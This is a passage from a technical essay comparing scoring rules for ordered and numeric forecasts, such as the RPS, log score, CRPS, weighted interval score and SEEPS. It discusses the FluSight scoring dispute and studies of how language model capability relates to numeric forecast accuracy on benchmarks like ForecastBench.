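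Their proposal caught on. The RPS settled the winner of the prediction challenge behind *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018), and Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, still describe it as the convention for ordered sports results. (Their own forecasts are of single games with two possible outcomes, so every RPS they report is also a Brier score.)

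### Wheatcroft's objection

Wheatcroft (2019; journal version 2021) argues in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that one result can't show which of two forecasts was better, because that depends on the true chances. If a match really had a 90% chance of a home win and a 10% chance of a draw, a forecast that gave the home win a 100% chance was bad, even if the home team won.

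Wheatcroft's best example uses a milder version of the contentious match and assumes that a home win was certain. The table gives the scores for both versions after a home win. Lower is better for every score.

| Example from | Home / draw / away | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinou and Fenton | 50 / 45 / 5 | 0.693 | 0.455 | 0.253 |
| | 55 / 10 / 35 | 0.598 | 0.335 | 0.325 |
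| Wheatcroft | 57 / 33 / 10 | 0.562 | 0.304 | 0.195 |
| | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.511 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

In Wheatcroft's version, the RPS ranks the 57/33/10 forecast higher, although that forecast gave less probability to the only possible outcome. It ranks higher because it gave 33% to a draw, which was impossible. Moving just three percentage points from the draw to the away win would reverse the ranking.

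A little algebra shows where this comes from. With three outcomes the RPS has two cut-points, "home win or not" and "away win or not", so it reduces to

$$\text{RPS} = (p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_A - o_A)^2 ,$$

which is the multi-category Brier score with the draw left out. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about draws and pay for it only through the other two probabilities.

Wheatcroft prefers the log score, the only local proper score for three or more outcomes. The reasoning is that a home win is almost no evidence of how likely a draw was, so there is no basis for rewarding or penalizing the probability a forecast gave to a draw. Differences in average log scores also convert directly into ratios of probabilities, as in the comparison of Metaculus bots with professionals.

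To test this, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches into probabilities. For each simulated match, Wheatcroft treated one set of probabilities as the truth, drew a result from it, and paired this true forecast with a slightly different one. The test measured how often each score gave the true forecasts the better average. When the rival forecasts were very close to the truth, the log score favored the true forecasts most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When the rival forecasts were further off, the Brier score and the RPS did about equally well, and the log score generally still did better.

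In another of the five matches, the RPS discards useful information about draws. Both forecasts give a home win a 60% chance, but one gives a draw 25% and an away win 15%, while the other reverses those two figures. The forecasts differ as much on draws as on away wins, but the RPS difference between them is the same after a draw as after a home win, so a draw counts as no more evidence than a result they rated equally likely. A quick calculation with Wheatcroft's set-up, in which each forecast gives the true probabilities half the time, suggests that separating them equally well takes about 60% more matches with the RPS than with the Brier score.

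The log score's win in these simulations is less informative than it looks. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test is better at telling two fully specified hypotheses apart. The log score should therefore be hard to beat when one forecaster has exactly the right probabilities. Real forecasters are all somewhat wrong, so the choice of score depends on which errors matter more, a question Wheatcroft mostly leaves to future work. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, found that among imperfect forecasts the log score favours those that err towards too much uncertainty, which a reader may not want.

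### When each score is right

The case for the RPS is strongest when people act on cut-points. In the inflation example, suppose a trade union will insist on an inflation clause if inflation looks likely to pass 2.5%. Forecaster A told the union that this was certain, and B gave it a 40% chance. Inflation passed 2.5%, so A's advice was much more useful, but a score that rates the two forecasts equally doesn't reflect that. The Brier score for one cut-point averages the losses of people with every possible probability threshold for acting, and the RPS averages these scores over the cut-points. It suits outcomes whose readers care about all the cut-points roughly equally.

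Wheatcroft replies to the gambler that anyone who wants to bet on the home team not losing should score that yes/no forecast separately. That's fair, but the separate score would be one of the two terms in the RPS. A benchmark that publishes one number for many unknown readers can reasonably add up such terms.

The RPS can favor the wrong forecast when an outcome can land at either end of the range but not in the middle. Suppose a company is awaiting a court ruling on its takeover, and its share price is equally likely to end up in the lowest or the highest of five bins. Forecaster C uses only those two bins, but gives 90% to the lowest and 10% to the highest. Forecaster D spreads the probability equally over the three middle bins, where the price cannot land. On average, D still gets the better RPS.

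| Forecaster | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 90% lowest, 10% highest | 1.20 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| D: a third on each middle bin | infinite | 1.33 | 1.56 |

D gets the better RPS despite giving no probability to any outcome that could happen. Questions like this are not rare in forecasting tournaments, which often cover court rulings and votes.

Wheatcroft's case against the RPS is the stronger one for football, because there are only three ordered outcomes and the RPS has no separate term for the draw, which people bet on. The RPS and CRPS are better headline scores for inflation or hospital admissions, where larger errors usually do more harm. Murphy's advice to report both scores that account for the order of the bins and scores that ignore it still seems right, because a disagreement between them suggests that a forecaster has put probability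 in the wrong place.

### How AI benchmarks score ordered questions

Forecasting tournaments accounted for the order of answers before today's AI benchmarks existed. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a four-year geopolitical tournament called ACE. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, analysed 76 of its questions, 21% of which had ordered answers. They scored the ordered questions with the RPS divided by the number of cut-points, using weights that made each ordered question count as much as an unordered one.

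*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) describes Metaculus's log score on numeric questions as a comparison between the forecaster's curve and a flat curve over the whole range. Probability near the truth adds nothing to the score in itself. In practice, though, people draw smooth curves, and a smooth curve that is high near the truth is usually fairly high at the truth, so near misses get some credit. They get no such credit on Metaculus's ordered multiple-choice questions, which is why the two forecasters tied in the earlier example about the temperature rank of March 2026. If both put their remaining 10% on "fourth to tenth", the RPS would be 0.65 for the one who favoured "first" and 1.45 for the one who favoured "outside the top ten".

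On Prophet Arena, the credit for a near miss depends on how the exchange words its contracts. Yang and colleagues average Brier scores over an event's markets, so if an exchange lists inflation as five separate ranges, forecasters A and B both get 0.72/5 = 0.144. If it lists the same outcome as four "above X%" markets, A gets 0.36/4 = 0.09 and B gets 1.08/4 = 0.27, because averaging Brier scores over nested thresholds gives the RPS divided by the number of cut-points. Li presents overlapping markets, such as the two on Bitcoin's price, as a complication that the Brier score can handle. It can, but it becomes a different score. A leaderboard that mixes both kinds of event gives credit for near misses on some numeric questions and not on others.

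Yuan and colleagues' FOReCAst benchmark has 2,256 Metaculus questions, including some about dates and quantities, and uses a version of the CRPS. The model gives one date or number and a confidence level, which the software turns into a bell curve that is wider when confidence is lower. The software then compares that curve with a second bell curve centred on the outcome, instead of with the outcome alone. The second curve's width depends on how much probability the Metaculus crowd had placed on the outcome just before the question resolved.

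This change makes the score improper. The best report is the average of the target curves the forecaster expects to face, which is the forecaster's belief blurred by the width of the target. Suppose a forecaster believes in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 days, and the target curve always has a standard deviation of 40 days. The best report has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50$ days, so the forecaster gains by overstating the uncertainty. A model that names the right date with full confidence also receives a penalty whenever the crowd was less sure. The ordinary CRPS, which uses the outcome as the target, has neither problem.

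| Benchmark or tournament | How it asks about an ordered outcome | Score | Credit for a near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | ordered bins | RPS divided by number of cut-points | yes |
| Metaculus, numeric | full curve | log score | only through smooth curves |
| Metaculus, multiple choice | bins | log score | no |
| Prophet Arena, separate ranges | one yes/no market per range | average Brier score | no |
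| Prophet Arena, "above X" markets | one yes/no market per threshold | average Brier score | yes |
| ForecastBench | one threshold | Brier score | no |
| FOReCAst | one value and a confidence level | modified CRPS | yes, but improper |

Quantile questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add to ForecastBench in fall 2026, work the other way round. The organiser fixes the probabilities and the forecaster supplies the numbers, for example a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile for next month's inflation. The standard score for these is the pinball loss. For a percentile level $\tau$, a reported value $q$ and an outcome $y$, it is

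$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

If the reported 90th percentile is 5%, the penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when inflation is 7% and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when it is 3%. Raising the reported percentile $q$ slightly adds $1-\tau$ per unit to the penalty when the outcome is below $q$ and subtracts $\tau$ per unit when it is above. The expected changes cancel when the forecaster believes the outcome has probability $\tau$ of falling below $q$, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the percentile they believe.

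Averaging the pinball loss over all percentile levels and doubling it gives the CRPS, so a quantile benchmark scored this way gives partial credit for near misses. A benchmark with only three percentiles roughly approximates the CRPS. Two forecasters with the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles get the same score, even if one thinks 15% inflation is impossible and the other gives it a 2% chance.

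## How the number and placement of bins change the score

An organiser can change a forecaster's score by listing the possible outcomes differently, even if the forecast, result and scoring rule stay the same. Suppose five basketball teams have a real chance of winning a championship. A forecaster gives them 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the favourite wins. The squared errors add up to 0.325. Prophet Arena divides that sum by the number of listed outcomes, so the forecaster scores 0.065 if the exchange lists only the five contenders and 0.011 if it lists all thirty teams in the league.

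### The number of outcomes

A forecaster who knows nothing about an event can spread the probability evenly over its $n$ outcomes. Under Prophet Arena's rule, this forecast scores $(n-1)/n^2$ whichever outcome occurs, so its score shrinks as $n$ grows. Other scores change differently with $n$. The values in the last column below are for outcomes that are ordered and equally likely.

| Outcomes | Brier score divided by number of outcomes | Brier score, undivided | Log score | Expected RPS divided by number of cut-points |
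|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.97 | 3.40 | 0.17 |

Listing more outcomes makes ignorance look better under the first rule and worse under the next two. Only the divided RPS stays roughly level.

Weighting events equally does not correct for this. It stops the largest events from dominating the 72,136 markets that Yang and colleagues collected, but scores can still have very different scales from one event to another. A forecaster who gives every team an equal chance scores only 0.032 worse than a perfect forecaster on a thirty-team championship, but 0.25 worse on a two-team game. Suppose a model raises the eventual champion from 3.3% to 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 29 teams. Its score improves by 0.024, the same gain as raising the winner of a two-team game from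 50% to 52.4%.

The raw scores are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues put the expected Brier score of a random guess at 0.25, which is correct for a forecaster who says 50% in every market. But if half the events had two outcomes and half had ten, a forecaster who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly would score 0.17. Comparisons with the market price are safer because they use the same events, although events with many outcomes still barely affect the comparison.

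In August 2025, Li wrote that Prophet Arena might later use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to weight events by how well they separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Yang and colleagues' paper, which covers events up to October 2025, still weights events equally.

A simpler fix is to divide each event's score by the score of an even spread. When outcomes are mutually exclusive, that divisor is a constant, so the result stays proper, and on every event a perfect forecast scores 0 and an even spread scores 1. The fix fails when markets overlap, and an exchange can still pad the list of outcomes. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of the five contenders and nothing to the other 25 teams would score 0.83, easily beating the even spread just by knowing which teams are bad.

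### Where the cut-points fall

The RPS gives every cut-point equal weight, so an organiser who crowds the cut-points into one part of the range increases the penalty for errors there.

Suppose inflation turns out to be 3.2%. Forecaster E split the probability evenly between 1.7% and 3.2%, and forecaster F split it evenly between 3.2% and 4.7%. Their errors are equal in size and opposite in direction, so the CRPS, which uses no bins, gives them the same score. One question writer, used to low inflation, sets the cut-points at 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 4%. Another, who remembers a price surge, sets them at 2.5%, 3.5%, 4% and 4.5%.

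| Cut-points | E's score | F's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 4% (RPS) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2.5%, 3.5%, 4%, 4.5% (RPS) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| None (CRPS) | 0.375 points | 0.375 points |

The RPS is strictly proper with either set of bins, so forecasters have no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but the choice of set changes which forecaster scores better. The log score ties the two forecasters with both sets, because each gave 50% to the correct bin. An organiser could approximate the CRPS by multiplying each penalty by the distance between neighbouring cut-points, but would still have to decide how much weight to give the open-ended bins.

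Wide bins hide differences between forecasters. The average US gasoline price in the earlier example was $4.103. One forecaster spreads probability evenly between $4.08 and $4.12, and another between $4.00 and $4.80. If a bin runs from $4 to $5, both gave it 100% and get a perfect score. The CRPS is 0.4 cents for the first and 17.7 cents for the second. A bin that everyone considers nearly certain improves all the average scores without showing who forecasts better.

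An open-ended bin hides how far off a forecast was. If the top bin is "3.5% or more" and inflation comes in at 3.6%, a forecaster who was certain it would be 15% gets a perfect score. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the US influenza competition, FluSight, used bins a tenth of a percentage point wide up to 13%, followed by a single bin from 13% to 100%.

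Equal-width bins make forecasts of high values score worse when uncertainty grows with the quantity being forecast. A forecaster whose typical error is 10% of the level will be off by 0.2 points, or two FluSight bins, when the level is 2%, and by 0.8 points, or eight bins, when it is 8%. At the higher level, the same relative accuracy spreads the probability over four times as many bins, which adds about 1.4 to the log score. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* notes that seasons with more illness tended to score worse under the FluSight system, and its forecasters rescaled the bins for small areas to correct for this.

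### The FluSight dispute

FluSight is the best-documented case of an organiser creating a new problem by trying to soften the effect of narrow bins. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the competition since the 2013/14 season. Teams gave a probability for every bin when forecasting the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, the weeks the season would start and peak, and the height of the peak.

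When bins are a tenth of a point wide, a forecast can be excellent for any practical purpose and still put little probability on the exact bin, so CDC also credited neighbouring bins. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers added the probabilities of the correct bin and one bin on either side before taking the logarithm in the 2015/16 season. In an example on CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* page, a team assigns 20%, 30% and 10% to weeks 44, 45 and 46, and the season starts in week 45. The team gets credit for 60%, a log score of 0.51. (CDC reports −0.51 because it does not negate the logarithm.) If a team gave the window no probability, CDC entered a penalty of 10 instead of infinity.

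In later seasons, the window grew to five bins on either side for the illness percentages and stayed at one week on either side for timing. Supporters of this "multibin" score argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance" and was less sensitive to later corrections of the illness data. Some entrants had doubts, including Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), who used the ordinary single-bin log score to choose the weights for their combined forecast in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, partly because that score is proper.

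In 2019, the statistician Johannes Bracher published a letter in the journal PNAS on the consequences of using an improper score, and Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, worked the argument out in full. Let $d$ be the number of neighbouring bins credited on each side, and let $\tilde p_t$ be the average probability over the window of $2d+1$ bins around bin $t$. The multibin score for outcome $y$ is then

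$$-\ln \sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{y+i} = -\ln \tilde p_y - \ln(2d+1).$$

The last term is the same for every forecast. The multibin score is therefore the ordinary log score of a blurred copy of the forecast, in which each bin's probability is spread equally over itself and its neighbours. Since the log score is proper, forecasters get their best expected score when the blurred copy matches their belief. They must therefore submit a forecast sharper than their belief to offset the blurring.

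Bracher worked through four beliefs about the peak week, with one week of tolerance on either side. The expected scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

| Belief, weeks 2 to 6 | Best report, weeks 2 to 6 | Expected score, honest | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 33, 33, 33, 0% | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0% | 0.270 | 0 |
| 8, 25, 33, 25, 8% | 0, 25, 50, 25, 0% | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| 17, 17, 33, 17, 17% | 0, 50, 0, 50, 0% | 0.637 | 0.462 |
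| 60, 20, 12.5, 5, 2.5% | 0, 91, 0, 9, 0% | 0.417 | 0.256 |

In the third row, the forecaster scores best by assigning zero probability to the week they consider most likely. In the fourth, they score best by assigning nearly all the probability to week 3, even though they believe week 2 is three times as likely.

The gains also appeared on real forecasts. Bracher took the 2016/17 national forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest teams, and replaced each with the version that would be expected to score best if the original were the team's true belief. The average score improved on all seven targets. The largest gain was on one-week-ahead illness, from 0.30 to 0.19, and the other gains were between 0.03 and 0.07. The altered one-week forecasts had many spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official. Bracher strongly doubted that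 any team had gamed the score on purpose, but pointed out that teams routinely tune their models to the organisers' metric, which could produce hedged forecasts without the developers noticing.

Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts, and his colleagues replied in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. Their own study of FluSight had already mentioned that the score was improper, so the dispute was over how much that mattered compared with having a score officials could understand. CDC chose the proper score and switched to the single-bin log score from the 2019/20 season. The change removed the incentive to sharpen forecasts but revived the original complaint, since a forecast that missed by one narrow bin again earned no credit for being close.

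### Quantiles and the weighted interval score

The COVID-19 pandemic then made bins impractical. Weekly deaths differed greatly between a small state and the whole country, and between spring and summer, and nobody had time to design bins for each case. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected US forecasts, instead asked teams for 23 quantiles, including the median. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) set out how to score them. Two of its four authors, Reich and Evan Ray, had signed the reply to Bracher's letter.

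Their method starts from the interval score. Take a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. The penalty is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

which is the width of the interval plus a charge for missing it. The charge grows with the distance of the miss, and it is steeper for intervals that claimed more certainty. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

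$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose a team forecasts hospital admissions with a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 120 and a 90% interval from 50 to 180. If there are 110 admissions, the interval scores are the widths, 40 and 130, and the WIS is (5 + 10 + 6.5)/2.5 = 8.6 admissions. If there are 200, the interval scores rise to 360 and 530 and the WIS to 66.6. The WIS equals twice the average pinball loss over the five reported quantiles, so it is proper and approximates the CRPS.

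The WIS also gives near misses the credit that the multibin score was meant to provide. When Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 FluSight models from 2016/17, the WIS agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS and very well with the multibin score. The same three models did best on every score. The WIS therefore offers much of the multibin score's leniency without its incentive to misreport.

That leniency has a drawback. Two of the 26 models had reasonably accurate central forecasts but tails that were far too thin, and they did comparatively well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the log score. In a constructed example, one forecast expects 60 cases with a standard deviation of 31, another expects 80 with a standard deviation of 27, and 190 occur. The first gets the better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its wider spread left slightly more probability that far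 out. The second gets the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, according to Bracher and colleagues' 2022 *Correction*) because it was closer. The second forecast was more useful for planning hospital beds, but the log score is the safer choice for someone whose main fear is an outcome that nobody considered possible.

The WIS is also measured in the units of the outcome, so large places and busy weeks dominate an average. Bracher and colleagues defend this for forecasts of a single disease, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should get a worse score than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Their argument doesn't apply to a benchmark that mixes inflation rates with hospital admissions, where the average would mostly reflect the admissions forecasts.

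FluSight switched to quantile forecasts of hospital admissions when it resumed in 2021/22. CDC now mostly reports a relative WIS, which in its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* compares each model with a baseline that carries the current value forward. A value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. This puts places of different sizes on one scale, but the baseline is hard to beat. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models did so in 2021–22. Because the format changed, the agency's ten-year review, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), has to use a log score for the seasons up to 2019/20 and a relative WIS for the later ones, which leaves FluSight without a continuous record.

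### Terciles

Meteorologists still use bins for many purposes and set the cut-points from past data. The seasonal outlooks in the earlier example have three categories, called terciles, each containing a third of the past years at a given location.

Each bin is equally likely based on past data alone, which removes several of the problems above. No bin is trivial or empty, and every place has the same number of bins. A forecast of one third for each bin has an expected RPS of 0.444 in a desert or a rainforest, so a score of 0.40 means much the same in either. A benchmark could set bins this way for any series with a long record, such as protest counts or share prices, by taking cut-points from past changes over the same horizon.

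However, terciles discard information about the size of an outcome. The top bin is open-ended, so a slightly wet summer and a catastrophic flood count as the same outcome. The cut-points are also of no use to a farmer who needs to know the chance of getting 300 millimetres of rain. And the bins become outdated when the climate shifts. If temperatures have warmed by half a standard deviation since the reference years, the true chances of the three bins are about 18%, 30% and 53% instead of a third each. A forecaster who knows only about the warming then gets a skill score of 0.14 against the old climatology, compared with 0.10 for the seasonal outlook in the earlier example. Benchmark questions about fast-growing quantities, such as AI companies' revenues, would be badly affected by this problem, and one-off events have no past record to divide into terciles.

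### SEEPS and local rainfall

Terciles also don't work for daily rain, because in many places more than a third of days are dry, and no cut-point can divide identical zeros. Two bins don't work either, because two categories cannot assess both whether it stays dry and how much rain falls, as Rodwell, Haiden and Richardson point out in *Developments in precipitation verification*.

The score they recommend, SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), comes from Rodwell and colleagues (2010) at the European weather centre ECMWF. It measures errors in "probability space", meaning by how often the local climate produces values between the forecast and the outcome, instead of in millimetres or degrees. *Linear error in probability space (LEPS)*, a page by the forecast-verification working group JWGFVR, explains the idea with temperature. A forecast of 7°C above average when the outcome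 is 5°C above, and a forecast of 1°C above average when the outcome is 1°C below, are both wrong by two degrees. If temperatures there have a standard deviation of 3°C, about 4% of days fall between the first pair and 26% between the second, so the first forecast, which correctly called an extreme, gets the smaller error.

SEEPS applies this to three categories. According to the documentation of the scoring software *scores*, a day is usually "dry" with 0.2 millimetres or less, "light" if its rain falls in the lower two thirds of the local record for wet days, and "heavy" otherwise. Five millimetres may be heavy in one town and light in another. The penalties depend on how common each category is. These are the values for a place that is dry on 60% of days:

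| Forecast | Day is dry (60%) | Light rain (27%) | Heavy rain (13%) | Average if issued every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1 |
| Light | 0.83 | 0 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Heavy | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows what "equitable" means. Someone who always forecasts the same category, or picks one at random, averages 1 in every climate, so a model can't look good in a dry region by never forecasting rain.

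Because SEEPS treats climates equally, its scores are fragile where rain is rare. The penalty for forecasting dry before heavy rain is 40 in a place that is dry on 95% of days, compared with 5 in the town that is dry on 60% of days, so a single storm can determine a dry place's average for the season. Rodwell and colleagues found SEEPS less sensitive to sampling uncertainty than other established scores, but only for sufficiently skilful systems. SEEPS also takes a category instead of a probability, and the category with the lowest expected penalty may be an unlikely one. If a forecaster in the 60% town believes the chances are 55% dry, 25% light and 20% heavy, the expected penalties are 1.31 for forecasting dry, 1.21 for light and 0.92 for heavy, so the best forecast is heavy rain, the category the forecaster considers least likely.

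## Numeric forecasts scored at a single threshold

SEEPS reduces a day's rainfall to three categories, and ForecastBench reduces a numeric outcome to two. A model answering the question about protests in Niger may be able to forecast their number in detail, but it can report only the probability of a rise of at least 10%. Still, Yes-or-No questions are easy to settle, and because the Brier score has no units, an organiser can average scores on questions about protests with scores on questions about share prices.

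The CRPS shows what the format discards, because it adds up Brier penalties over every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster's cumulative curve is $F$ and the true one is $Q$. At a threshold $x$, the forecaster's excess score, meaning the expected penalty minus the penalty the true probability would get, is $(F(x)-Q(x))^2$. The excess CRPS is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x)-Q(x)\big)^2\,dx .$$

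A benchmark with one threshold measures the gap between the two curves at a single point, so two forecasts that agree at that point get the same score.

Suppose there were 100 protests this month, and two models forecast whether there will be at least 110 next month. Each gives a probability of 40%, but the first spreads it evenly between 110 and 130 protests and the second between 110 and 1,000. If 105 protests happen, both models get a Brier score of 0.16. Under the CRPS, the probability above 110 adds 1.1 protests to the first model's penalty and 47 to the second's.

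### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a hospital's weekly emergency admissions follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Forecaster G has the right mean but a standard deviation of 40, and forecaster H has the right standard deviation but a mean of 110. These are their excess scores:

| Scored on | G: too uncertain | H: ten too high | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
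| More than 80 admissions? | 0.022 | 0.008 | H |
| More than 100? | 0 | 0.037 | G |
| More than 120? | 0.022 | 0.022 | tie |
| More than 140? | 0.018 | 0.002 | H |
| CRPS, all thresholds | 1.83 admissions | 1.40 admissions | H |

Scoring at any of the four thresholds rewards honest forecasts, but which forecaster scores better depends on the threshold. G scores better only near 100, where a question writer would naturally put the cut-point to ask "Will next week be busier than usual?" A manager deciding how many spare beds to staff cares more about 140. G puts the chance of exceeding 140 at 16%, but the true chance is 2%.

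### When more capable models look worse

In May 2026, researchers at the institute that runs ForecastBench reported that this choice can reverse the apparent effect of AI progress. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability across many benchmarks. Most comparisons cover 26 to 28 models because some models didn't give usable answers to every set of questions.

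Some of the questions came from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. A model read a report on a game in progress and forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as a civilization's treasury or number of technologies at a later turn. The models also answered yes/no questions about the same games. Another set of questions used weekly measles counts from US states before the vaccine, covering 1,339 state-seasons between 1928 and 1962.

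The table gives rank correlations between capability and accuracy. A value of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

| Forecasts | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Freeciv, percentiles, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Freeciv, percentiles, quantities that can fall | CRPS | −0.51 |
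| The same percentiles, turned into one yes/no forecast | Brier | +0.50 |
| Measles, percentiles, 16 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.40 |
| The same percentiles, at nine thresholds | Brier | +0.28 to +0.55 |

The fourth row rules out the explanation that models are simply better at yes/no questions. The researchers drew a cumulative curve through each model's five percentiles, read off the probability of exceeding the median outcome across the 55 games, and scored that probability. Scoring the same forecasts this way reversed the sign of the correlation.

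To find the cause, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics. Models received 60 days of rising case counts and forecast 30 to 210 days ahead. An intervention between day 70 and day 149 cut transmission by 30% to 70%. More capable models again had worse CRPS, with a correlation of about −0.57. When the series grew in a straight line before crashing, the correlation was positive, between +0.52 and +0.70 depending on the type of crash. The researchers concluded that the problem comes from accelerating growth that can reverse, but they did not test accelerating growth without a reversal.

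They then split the CRPS into its pinball losses, one for each percentile, and found that the extra loss was concentrated in the 90th. More capable models identified the growth, extrapolated it further and set that percentile higher, while their 10th percentiles were no better or worse at capturing low outcomes. The pinball loss penalises a 90th percentile only lightly for being too high, unless it is extremely high. If 200 cases occur, a model that set its 90th percentile at 100 gets a penalty of 0.9 × 100 = 90. A model that set it at 100,000 gets 0.1 × 99,800 = 9,980, about 110 times as much.

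Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases when forecasting measles 20 weeks ahead, while some of the best averaged around 400 at 16 weeks. The researchers also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that continued a bare list of case numbers. They tested these on artificial epidemics in simulated populations of at most a million. At 210 days ahead, the largest version without chat training had a CRPS of about 67,000, and the chat-trained version had one of about 36 quadrillion, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest tenth of results.

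These figures also explain how capable models could do better at all nine measles thresholds and still have the worse CRPS. The nine thresholds were the 10th to 90th percentiles of the actual outcomes, but the CRPS sums over all thresholds, including those above the highest outcome. A forecast that runs up to 100,000 cases is penalized at every one of those higher thresholds.

How far the pattern generalises is less certain. The correlations kept their sign when the researchers removed any one developer's models. But the Freeciv correlation shrank to −0.26 without the treasury questions, and the measles correlation at 16 weeks shrank to −0.20 without Mistral's three models. Neither is distinguishable from zero. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had reversed, so those results can't show how often the problem arises.

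### A second study with the opposite sign

Six months later, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models made better numeric forecasts. It shares three of its four authors with the May study but does not cite it. It scored percentiles from 24 models against 1,000 replays of each simulated world, using a version of the CRPS that measures the excess over the true distribution and rescales it so that different quantities are comparable. The correlation with capability was +0.82 in a city-building game, +0.75 in an epidemic simulator and +0.59 in Freeciv, where it was positive at every horizon.

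They also found that upper percentiles were too low, whereas the May study had blamed percentiles that were too high. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, they exceeded it 55.8% of the time on average. In the measles data, they exceeded it 60.4% of the time at 2 weeks and 82.3% at 20 weeks, and the rate was above 25% for all 28 models. Telling the models that the numbers were measles cases did not help. On a smaller matched set at 20 weeks, the rate was 85.5% without that information and 91.8% with it.

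The two findings about upper percentiles are compatible, because one counts misses and the other adds up the penalties for them. The May study's own figures show the same shortfall. On measles at 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to the right rate. So most forecasts were too low, the better models were too low less often, and a minority of very large overshoots determined the average CRPS. The frequency of low forecasts on measles does not fit the May study's explanation that capable models lose on the more common series, where outcomes stay near the middle.

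Part of the measles shortfall may also come from how the researchers built the set. The May study describes the state-seasons as not selected for severity, but Lee and colleagues call the set selected and retrospective, because it includes only sufficiently large outbreaks and starts each forecast before the peak, which nobody could have located at the time. A forecaster who was well calibrated over all seasons would seem to forecast too low on seasons chosen because cases were about to climb.

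The opposite signs are harder to reconcile, but for epidemics the tasks differ enough to explain them. The simulator questions look only 20 and 40 days ahead and include the disease's parameters, while the May study presented its artificial epidemics as unlabelled numbers and found that the problem grew with the horizon. There is no contradiction on measles, because Lee and colleagues report how often outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile but not how the CRPS varied with capability.

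The Freeciv results do conflict, possibly because the mix of questions differs. The May study found a negative correlation for each of the four quantities that can fall, such as territory, and a positive one for the number of technologies, which cannot fall. In the November set, questions about technologies and wonders make up 82 of the 300 numeric questions and 58% of the total rescaled CRPS. Lee and colleagues warn against inferring from this share that those questions drive the correlation. Scoring the newer models on the older questions would settle the matter, but nobody has published that test. Until someone does, it would be wrong to conclude that smarter models are worse at numeric forecasting in general.

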